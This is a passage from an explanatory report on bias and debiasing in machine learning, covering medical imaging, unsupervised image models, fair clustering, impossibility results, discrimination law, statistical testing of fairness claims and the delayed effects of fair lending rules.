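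In 2021, American researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict how much pain each patient reported, using 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people. They then tested it on 1,295 other people. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients were 10.6 points worse off on average. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same score from the network reduced it to 6.1. Gaps by income and education also shrank:

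| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grades leave out. The omission could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's score in a simulated rule for surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%. They could not test whether those patients would benefit, or identify which features of the knee the network relied on.

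A good part of the network's improvement over the grades does not depend on recognising Black patients' X-rays and predicting more pain for them. The network predicted pain better than the grades did even within racial groups. Perhaps more convincingly, a network trained on no Black patients could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet its score still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much on average, so including Black patients in the training data seems to have helped considerably.

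However, the network's standard of severity came from people. The researchers chose reported pain as the target, started from a network already trained on ImageNet's labels, and trained it to predict the radiologists' grades as a secondary task. This is closer to the change of label in the American health programme, where illness replaced cost. It worked because people had reason to think that patients' reports were a better guide than the grades for this purpose.

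### Removing the labels or changing the pictures

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, come closer to the original hope. They used SwAV to train networks on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram pictures, with no labels and no filtering, and compared them with networks trained on ImageNet. In one test, they took faces from 2,982 videos, found the most similar face for each in a second collection, and checked whether the two had the same recorded gender:

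| Training | Correct for women | Correct for men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 |
| Instagram, without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 |
| Instagram, without labels, much larger network | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 |

The first three networks have the same design. Dropping the labels while keeping ImageNet's pictures widened the gap, which narrowed only when the pictures changed as well. Goyal and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied pictures and a larger network. Instagram also supplied far more pictures, and more of them show people, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of quantity or subject.

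In another test, removing the labels did help. The researchers gave all the networks some further training on labelled pictures and had them label faces. The network first trained with ImageNet's labels gave 6.0% of lighter-skinned women an animal label such as "ape" or "swine", compared with 0.2% for the network first trained on ImageNet without labels. But the largest Instagram network had a new gap, labelling about 90% of women's faces "face" or "people" and fewer than 60% of men's.

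The results for household objects also look better in relative terms than in absolute ones. The largest Instagram network's accuracy was 24% higher than that of the network trained on ImageNet's labels for objects from low-income homes, and 11% higher for objects from high-income homes. Its accuracy was still 59.7% for low-income homes and 86.6% for high-income homes, so the gap narrowed from 30 percentage points to 27.

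"Uncurated" here means that the researchers did not select the pictures, except that they left out those from the EU to comply with its privacy law. Instagram's users had already chosen what to photograph and post. Goyal and colleagues ask developers not to treat the results as approval for any particular use.

### Stereotypes learned without labels

Pictures can teach a network stereotypes without any help from labels. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested two networks, iGPT and SimCLRv2, that had learned from ImageNet's pictures without using its labels. They adapted a psychological test of the associations people make between, say, men and careers. Each picture of a man or a woman gets a score:

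score = average similarity to career pictures − average similarity to family pictures

The effect size is the men's average score minus the women's, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2, so both networks placed men closer to careers and women closer to families. Both also placed White people closer to tools and Black people closer to weapons.

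Eight of 15 associations known from research on people appeared in at least one of the two networks, including a harmless preference for flowers over insects. The evidence is uneven, because many of the tests used fewer than ten pictures of each group and Steed and Caliskan accepted results at a lenient 10% significance level. Chance alone would produce about three positive results in 30 tests. They found 13, which is too many to dismiss, even though some of the tests overlap. The other seven associations appeared in neither network, and one of them, a general preference for White over Black faces, was slightly reversed.

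iGPT strongly associated lighter skin with pleasant pictures, while SimCLRv2 did not. SimCLRv2's training alters the colours of its pictures, and Steed and Caliskan suspect that such alterations push it towards recognising objects and away from social patterns. If they are right, a technical setting that few people would consider an ethical choice affects which stereotypes a network learns.

They trace the associations to the way the web portrays people. Earlier studies of image collections had found men pictured more often with suits and ties, and women more often with flowers. People had also gathered ImageNet's pictures by searching for human categories, so those categories influenced the training even though the networks never received the labels. As with the similar tests of language models, an association between pictures is not in itself an unfair decision, but it would matter if a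 company built a tool for rating video interviews on such a network.

### Race in medical scans

Data that seem unrelated to social categories can still reveal them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

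The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' ability to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers found no single part of the image that held the information, so they doubt that anyone could remove it.

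Some kinds of medical data are less revealing. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race much less accurately and did not carry over well to other hospitals. The networks seemed to be picking up other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from the values of patients' vital signs alone.

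Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks on race labels, so their study shows that medical images contain information about race, but not that a network trained without those labels would sort patients by race. It also did not document any new disparity in diagnosis. Still, because the information is present, a developer cannot assume that learned categories are neutral just because no race labels were used. For example, if an algorithm clustered the loan applicants by district, a bank that treated the southern cluster worse would mostly be treating group B worse.

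### Making clusters fair

Clusters can also describe some groups less accurately than others. Suppose 60 applicants in group A all have the value 4 on some feature, and 40 applicants in group B all have the value 2. If k-means puts all 100 in one cluster, its centre is their average, 3.2. The centre is 1.2 away from each member of B but only 0.8 away from each member of A, because B is the smaller group.

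Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov found gaps of this kind in several datasets and described different definitions of a fair clustering in *Towards Fair Unsupervised Learning* (2022). "Social fairness" requires the average distance to the centre to be the same for every group, which in this example moves the centre to 3. "Balance" requires each cluster to contain the groups in the same proportions, so every cluster of applicants would be 60% A and 40% B. "Individual fairness" requires similar people to get similar results.

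These definitions can conflict. A single cluster containing everyone is perfectly balanced but, as the example shows, can still fit one group worse. Balance and social fairness also require recording who belongs to A and B, which brings back the categories that clustering was supposed to replace. Individual fairness avoids this but needs a measure of similarity, and there is no neutral way to choose one.

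### Why data alone do not settle the categories

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a surprising result about similarity in 1969. Suppose loan applicants are described only by whether they have a steady job and whether they live in the north, which gives four kinds of applicant. Any property defined from these two facts is either true or false of each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties, including one true of everyone and one true of no one.

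Any two of the four kinds share exactly four properties. A shared property must be true of both, and it can be true or false of each of the other two kinds, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. A northerner with a steady job therefore has as many properties in common with a southerner without one as with a southerner who has one. One of the four properties that the first pair shares is "either has a steady job and lives in the north, or does neither".

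Most people would call that property contrived and give it less weight than "has a steady job". Watanabe's point is that similarity appears only once some properties count for more than others. The weights may come from a person, the choice of columns or the design of a network. Some weightings are still better than others. A bank that wants to predict repayment, for example, has a sound reason to give more weight to jobs than to contrived combinations. The "bias" the theorem requires is only a preference for some properties over others, so the theorem does not show that every classification is prejudiced.

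Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered algorithms that receive only the distances between items and divide the items into clusters. Lecture notes from Columbia University set out his three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number, as when miles become kilometres, does not change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible division into clusters results from some set of distances.
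- Consistency: moving members of the same cluster closer together, and different clusters further apart, does not change the clusters.

No algorithm can meet all three. Richness implies that some set of distances puts every applicant in a separate cluster, and that another set puts at least two applicants together. If we multiply the second set by a large enough number, every distance in it exceeds the corresponding distance in the first, and scale invariance keeps the two applicants together. But the enlarged distances can also be reached from the first set by moving separate clusters further apart, so consistency requires every applicant to remain separate, which is a contradiction.

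People get around Kleinberg's theorem by relaxing one of its conditions. A bank that fixes the number of clusters in advance, for instance, gives up richness. Other researchers have since shown that some standard algorithms satisfy modified versions of the conditions, though k-means does so only when the data fall into clear clusters. The theorem has nothing to do with social groups. It counts against the idea of one correct, all-purpose clustering method, but a particular method may still suit a particular job.

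In a "disentangled" embedding, each number stands for one underlying factor. Such embeddings would be very useful for debiasing, since a developer could find the number that stands for gender and ignore it. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee such an embedding, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

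Suppose the bank's records depend on two independent factors, an applicant's skill with money, s, and the advantages of their background, b. Both follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define two new factors:

u = (s + b) / √2 and v = (s − b) / √2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a model can produce exactly the same records from them as from s and b. An algorithm that has only the records cannot determine which pair is real. If it learns u and v, deleting either number removes half the information about skill and leaves half the information about background. The theorem extends this to other distributions of independent factors. In the earlier result about two bank branches, the same pooled records likewise fitted two different histories.

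Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of settings and chance differences between training runs seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels. They stress that disentangling may still be possible in practice, because real data may have a structure that researchers can exploit with a well-chosen assumption, but they object to leaving that assumption unstated.

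### Groups the law does not recognise

Discrimination law may not protect the members of a learned category that does not correspond to sex, ethnicity or any other protected attribute. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls such categories "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners, video gamers or gamblers. Others are based on patterns in mouse movements, pixels or web traffic that no language has a word for.

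Suppose the bank refuses a cluster of 20 applicants because of how they scroll through its website, and 12 of them belong to group A and 8 to group B. All applicants are split between the groups in the same proportion, so the refusals do not put either group at a particular disadvantage. Even if all 20 were creditworthy, they would have no claim based on group membership. A company could deliberately design mixed clusters to hide a disadvantage for women or an ethnic minority.

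European courts are unlikely to fill this gap by themselves. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that obesity is not in itself a protected ground under the employment equality directive, though it can count as a disability. In *Parris*, a man's civil partner was denied a survivor's pension because the couple had not formed their partnership before the man turned 60, when the law did not yet allow it. The court declined to recognise a new category combining age and sexual orientation. Wachter thinks a court this cautious is unlikely to protect a group such as video gamers.

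She nevertheless argues that it should be possible to protect algorithmic groups. Discrimination law helps people get access to jobs, goods and services, and plan their lives. A student who knows that a university selects on grades can study harder, but an applicant who is refused for scrolling the wrong way does not know the rule, cannot sensibly plan around it and may face a different one next month. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability", because the trait is as far outside the person's control as one they were born with. In her view, publishing the rule would not be enough if people still could not do anything about it.

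Much of the case against protecting these groups comes from her own analysis. People who scroll slowly have no shared history of oppression, nobody regards them as inferior, and they don't think of themselves as a group. Their cluster may vanish when the bank retrains its model, which makes it hard to say who could sue. Every scoring model also divides people into those above and below a cut-off, so protecting all such groups could turn any refusal into a discrimination claim and draw attention away from groups with a long record of mistreatment. Some of the criteria may also be reasonable, since a lender that charges heavy gamblers more could well have evidence that they default more often.

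These objections are strong against adding scrollers or gamers to a list that includes sex and ethnicity, but weaker against Wachter's underlying concern. A lender could be required to show that each criterion is stable, supported by evidence and acceptable as a reason for refusing somebody, whatever group the person belongs to. She connects her proposal with a "right to reasonable inferences" in data protection law, which suggests a similar duty. Such a duty would matter most where many lenders use the same model, since they could all refuse an applicant for the same obscure reason.

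## Testing a debiased system and deciding whether to use it

A bank that has cleaned its records, corrected its model or regrouped its applicants still has to test whether its decisions have become fairer. The tests are fairly simple, and each can reveal a failure that the others miss. With only a few dozen applicants in each group, even a perfect result leaves a lot of doubt.

### The tests, in order

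The bank should first test the system on real applicants from its target population whose records it did not use to build or adjust it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, set separate cut-offs for each group in eight evaluations, on subjects ranging from farm loans to school results. The parity gap started above 0.2 in 14 combinations of dataset and model, and the cut-offs narrowed it in nine. They also narrowed it in the other five when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on held-out data. A model's scores are usually more accurate for people in its training data, so cut-offs that equalise approval rates among them may not do so for anyone else. The bank therefore needs separate sets of applicants for training the model, setting the cut-offs and testing the system.

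A test of a debiased system should use several measures, because a system can improve on one by getting worse on another. It should also report each group's own rates, to reveal any levelling down. Even a full set of measures can mislead if they all rely on the same doubtful records. Narla cites a 2026 study of hiring data by Sariola and others, in which resampling seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which typically compare how employers respond to matched applications.

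The bank then repeats the comparison for combinations of traits, such as women in group B. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) measured gaps across combinations of race and gender in models that predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Their test data cover 2,383 patients, of whom 679 are Black and about 15% had a stroke. If half of the Black patients were women, and those women had strokes at the average rate, any estimate of how many strokes a model misses in Black women would be based on about 50 cases.

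Training the system several times shows how much of the result is due to chance. Narla found that the gaps changed between runs even when the random settings of all three models were fixed. The tool that set the cut-offs made some borderline decisions at random, and its random setting had not been fixed. Fixing it made the results repeatable, but a bank that fixes every setting and runs the test once will not learn how much the gap can vary between runs.

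The bank should also test the system under changed conditions. Souligne and colleagues developed their models on patients from six US states in 2018 and 2019, and tested them on patients from five other states in the following two years. The share of Black patients was 9% in the first group and 28% in the second, and the stroke rate doubled. A hospital in the other five states would have learned much less about how the models would perform there from a test on randomly chosen patients from the first six.

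Finally, the bank can probe for traces of the attribute that debiasing was supposed to remove. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) did this for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. One well-known debiasing method identifies a direction that separates "he" from "she" and moves all words not gendered by definition to zero along it. Another concentrates most of the gender information in a single number, which developers can leave out. Both methods greatly reduced bias as measured along the gender direction.

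Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most female, and used k-means to split them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time after the first debiasing method and 85.6% after the second, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words, and it predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after the second.

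"Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A model that sorts job applications could learn to mark down applications containing these related words without using any explicitly female word. The experiment concerns the most strongly gendered words in embeddings that are now old, and a trace of gender does not by itself make a decision unfair. A bank can run a similar test by training several types of model to guess people's group from its corrected records.

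### How much a gap of zero proves

Suppose the bank tests its system on 60 new applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and it approves 58% of each, as nearly as whole people allow. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)) = √(0.58 × 0.42 × (1/60 + 1/40)) = 0.10

The 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 20 percentage points. The test makes a gap as large as the original 30 points unlikely, but the true gap could still be 20 points in favour of either A or B.

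Narrower comparisons are even less certain:

| Comparison | Test cases | Rate in both groups | 95% range around a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in A and B | 60 and 40 | 58% | ±20 points |
| Approvals of men and women in B | 20 and 20 | 58% | ±31 points |
| Approvals of creditworthy people in A and B | 42 and 16 | 80% | ±23 points |
| Approvals in A and B, larger test | 936 and 624 | 58% | ±5 points |

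To make the range a quarter as wide, the bank needs about 16 times as many applicants. Testing few people therefore makes it easy to report "no statistically significant difference." It is better to decide in advance on the largest acceptable gap, say 10 points, and to claim success only if the whole range lies within it. With 100 applicants, the bank would fail this test even if it measured no gap, and it would need about 390 to pass. The range accounts only for chance in which applicants are tested, not for differences between training runs or wrong labels.

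Small numbers also make it hard to monitor a system after launch. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up how far the parity gap exceeds 0.11 in each period and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. If the gap settled at 0.13, each month would add 0.02 and the alert would come in the sixth month, even though no single month's gap would look serious. Narla tested the monitor only on a simulated shift. With 100 real applicants a month, the measured gap would exceed 0.11 by chance in about 27% of months even if the true gap were zero, so the bank would probably have to pool several months or accept false alarms.

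### How often debiasing works

Large comparisons give little reason to assume that any particular method will pass these tests. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied 17 methods to eight standard tasks with seven types of model, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases. Predictive performance fell significantly in an average of 53% of cases across 11 measures, and accuracy fell in 66%. Both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of cases.

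The methods reduced the parity gap in 59% of cases and the equal-opportunity gap in 52%, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. The most successful method achieved the best trade-off between fairness and performance in just 30% of cases. Reweighting did the least damage to performance, lowering it in 27% of cases. Chen and colleagues say this is because reweighting leaves features and labels unchanged.

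A method's effect also depends on the dataset. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven methods on 44 datasets, with different choices of sensitive attribute, and trained 5,440 models in all. Many of the methods changed the measures by no more than 0.01, and the ranking of methods varied considerably between datasets. Every method's effect depended partly on how well the other columns predicted the sensitive attribute, which fits the earlier evidence on proxies. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

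Correcting a system that is already nearly fair can make it worse. In Narla's evaluations, separate cut-offs widened the gap in three of the four cases where it started below 0.05. That is a very small sample, and a gap near zero has little room to shrink, but a bank with no sizeable gap still has little to gain from a correction.

Who gains and who loses also matters. For tables of data, *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that all eight methods it tested tended to lower approval rates and recall for the privileged group and raise them for the other group. Such a transfer is easier to defend than levelling down, which makes some people worse off without helping anyone, although people who are denied loans because of the transfer may disagree.

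Simulated data can help explain why results vary so much, because researchers know what bias they put in. Souligne and colleagues built sets of artificial patient records, each with a fault that one of their methods was designed to correct. On average, single methods narrowed the equalised-odds gap by 0.018 and lowered AUC by 0.001, while combinations narrowed the gap by 0.033 and lowered AUC by 0.013. On the real stroke data, where nobody knew the fault, only 22.3% of runs with one method and 26.2% with a combination narrowed the gap. On average, single methods widened it by 0.072 and combinations by 0.163.

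Some combinations did work on the real data. Combining reweighting with an ensemble (several models trained on group-balanced samples) cut one model's gap from 0.063 to 0.014, while its AUC fell only from 0.824 to 0.813. But the best score out of dozens of combinations is probably partly luck, so a hospital would need to test the chosen combination on patients whose data wasn't used to choose it.

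Two other simulations suggest that the choice of method depends on the goal and the type of bias. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) created loan applicants in two groups and varied the groups' sizes and the prejudice in their scores. When models were trained on all the data at once, a demographic parity rule gave the fairest results in all 16 scenarios, but an equalised-odds rule gave the best predictions in 14. The labels already contained the prejudice, so the quality of the predictions was partly a measure of agreement with prejudiced decisions. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), one method ranked well when the labels were biased but worst when the bias was in the measurement of a proxy. A bank that doesn't know where its gap comes from therefore can't rely on such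 rankings to choose a method.

### When a fair rule does harm later

A test on past applicants cannot show how the decisions will affect people's lives. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans change its borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability r,

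expected change in score = 75 × r − 150 × (1 − r)

This is positive when r is above two thirds. The bank needs safer borrowers than that to break even, with r at 0.80 if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. Loans to people with r between two thirds and 0.80 lose the bank money but help the borrowers on average, so a fairness rule that leads the bank to lend to them does some good. Below two thirds, the average borrower is worse off for getting a loan.

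In the loan table, demographic parity at group A's rate means approving 12 more people in group B. Suppose the 16 people whom the officers approved each have a 90% chance of repaying. The effect on the average score of all 40 applicants in group B depends on the other 12:

| Loans in group B | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The original 16 only | +21 |
| 12 more, each with an 80% chance of repaying | +30 |
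| 12 more, each with a 50% chance | +10 |
| 12 more, each with a 30% chance | −4 |

At 50%, the group still gains, but by less than it would have without the rule. At 30%, parity lowers its average score.

Liu and colleagues ran the model on the same American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and White borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, parity did not lower it, presumably because the bank lent cautiously to everyone. Neither equal opportunity nor maximising profit lowered the average in either case. But the researchers also found settings in which equal opportunity did harm and parity helped.

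The risk of harm is smaller if the bank has been underestimating group B, because more of the extra borrowers will then repay. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the fairness formula and choosing the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. That requires a good forecast of how loans affect people. Their own model covers only one round of lending and assumes that refusals leave scores unchanged on average.

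Later effects can also be a reason to choose a fairer rule. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a lender would have done better with one. For rules that never lower any group's approval rate, the answer depends on how approval affects disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point. If these applicants later cost the lender less if approved than if refused, giving fairness enough weight is both fairer and less costly than giving it little. If the rule can also reduce approvals in the advantaged group, the lender's gain on one group must outweigh its loss on the other.

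A lender that measures its costs by prediction errors may see those costs fall because its applicants are doing worse. For example, it can easily make the correct decision to refuse someone whose credit score collapsed after a default. The lender should therefore track what happens to borrowers separately from its own results.

### The objection that debiasing narrows the question

Some critics think that even a system that passed every test would answer too narrow a question. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, and Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, make overlapping versions of this objection. Combined, their arguments run roughly as follows:

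1. Fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as courts or credit markets, and not of the models they use.
2. Debiasing changes data, models and outputs, and takes the task and the institution as given.
3. A model's effect on people depends on things outside it, including who acts on its output and what caused the disparity.
4. A model can therefore satisfy a fairness measure while the institution stays unjust, or becomes more so.
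5. Passing the test still looks like approval, which shields the institution from harder questions.

The people who use a debiased model can reintroduce bias. In courts, a risk tool may guarantee equal treatment at certain cut-offs, but that guarantee fails when judges depart from its recommendations, which they often do, sometimes in biased ways. The same could happen at the bank. If the model approves 58% of each group, and loan officers overrule one approval in ten in group A and one in four in group B, the final approval rates are 52% and 44%.

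The cause of a disparity matters because a correction can reward the wrong people. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real admissions data from a computer science graduate programme, in which an algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It favoured applicants in fields that women chose more often, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in fields such as machine learning. This left women applying in the most male-dominated fields worse off.

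Most fairness measures also compare only groups. A judge who refuses parole to everybody treats all groups equally but wrongs many of the people in them. Legal cases also depend on more than a number. Selbst and colleagues point out that under the American 80 percent rule, a low ratio is only the first step in a case about hiring. The employer can then argue that its test is necessary for the job, and the worker can answer that a less discriminatory test would have worked equally well.

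As an example of how a system can appear to be approved, Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring company Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based only on demographic parity.

One reply is that measurement can expose a hidden injustice, as national statistics did in the Dutch student-grant case. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that many fairness measures help find disparities that deserve investigation.

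Defenders of debiasing can also point out that human decisions are biased. If the bank abandons its model, the decisions go back to the loan officers, who may have misjudged group B earlier. The evidence about judges supports both sides, since people who override a fair score in biased ways may decide no better without one. The bank should test its officers' decisions in the same way as the model's.

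A partial repair can be better than a long wait for a complete one. In the American health programme, a new label made the scores much fairer to Black patients, although access to medical care remained unequal.

These replies are convincing against giving up debiasing altogether, but neither group of critics proposes that. They are weaker against the last step of the objection, because a real improvement can still be used to shield a system from criticism. The case for partial repair is strongest when a harmful system is already in use. If the bank has not yet launched its model, waiting for better evidence may do applicants little harm.

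### Who decides, and what a claim of debiasing should state

Developers can run the tests, but they have no special authority to decide which inequalities are acceptable. Livingston's *Q&A* (2026) with Jing Tian, an information systems researcher at Penn State, describes one way to divide the work. In this arrangement, an organisation's central team sets minimum standards for monitoring, documentation and human approval, and the team responsible for each system adapts them. AI agents look for disparities and test possible corrections, and people decide which corrections to make. Oversight is closer where the stakes are higher.

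Tian also wants organisations to seek the views of users and others affected. In a hospital emergency department, for example, a physician may want the same criteria for everyone, a patient advocate may want priority for underserved communities, and an administrator may want to treat as many people as possible. But the organisation that benefits from the system would still have the final say. For a lender, it would be reasonable to give a regulator or an independent reviewer the power to stop a launch, and to have applicants from group B help choose the standard.

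Whoever decides needs a claim specific enough to dispute. "Our lending model is free of bias" is not. If the bank had run the larger test in the earlier table, it could say something like this:

| What the claim must state | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Standard | Equal approval rates in A and B, chosen because a review suggested that officers had underrated group B |
| Groups | A and B as applicants described themselves, with separate results for men and women |
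| Label | The model learned from officers' opinions, some of which were probably wrong |
| Data | 1,560 applicants from this year, none of them used for training or for setting cut-offs |
| Uncertainty | No measured gap, with a 95% range of 5 points either way; about 8 points for men and women within B, if B is half women |
| Remaining harms | Some of the extra borrowers may default, and the two communities within B may still get very different results |

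A regulator could ask to see the review of the officers' decisions, and a community group could ask for separate figures for its members. The bank should also say when it ran the test and when it will repeat it, because its applicants will change.

The people deciding must also be free to reject the system. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, a guide based on the work of Selbst and colleagues, includes the trap of failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. The bank would do better not to use the model if it had no labels it trusted, or if the tests could not rule out a gap larger than it could defend. It could keep its loan officers, have a second officer review the refusals in group B, and collect repayment records from a small random sample of refused applicants before trying again.
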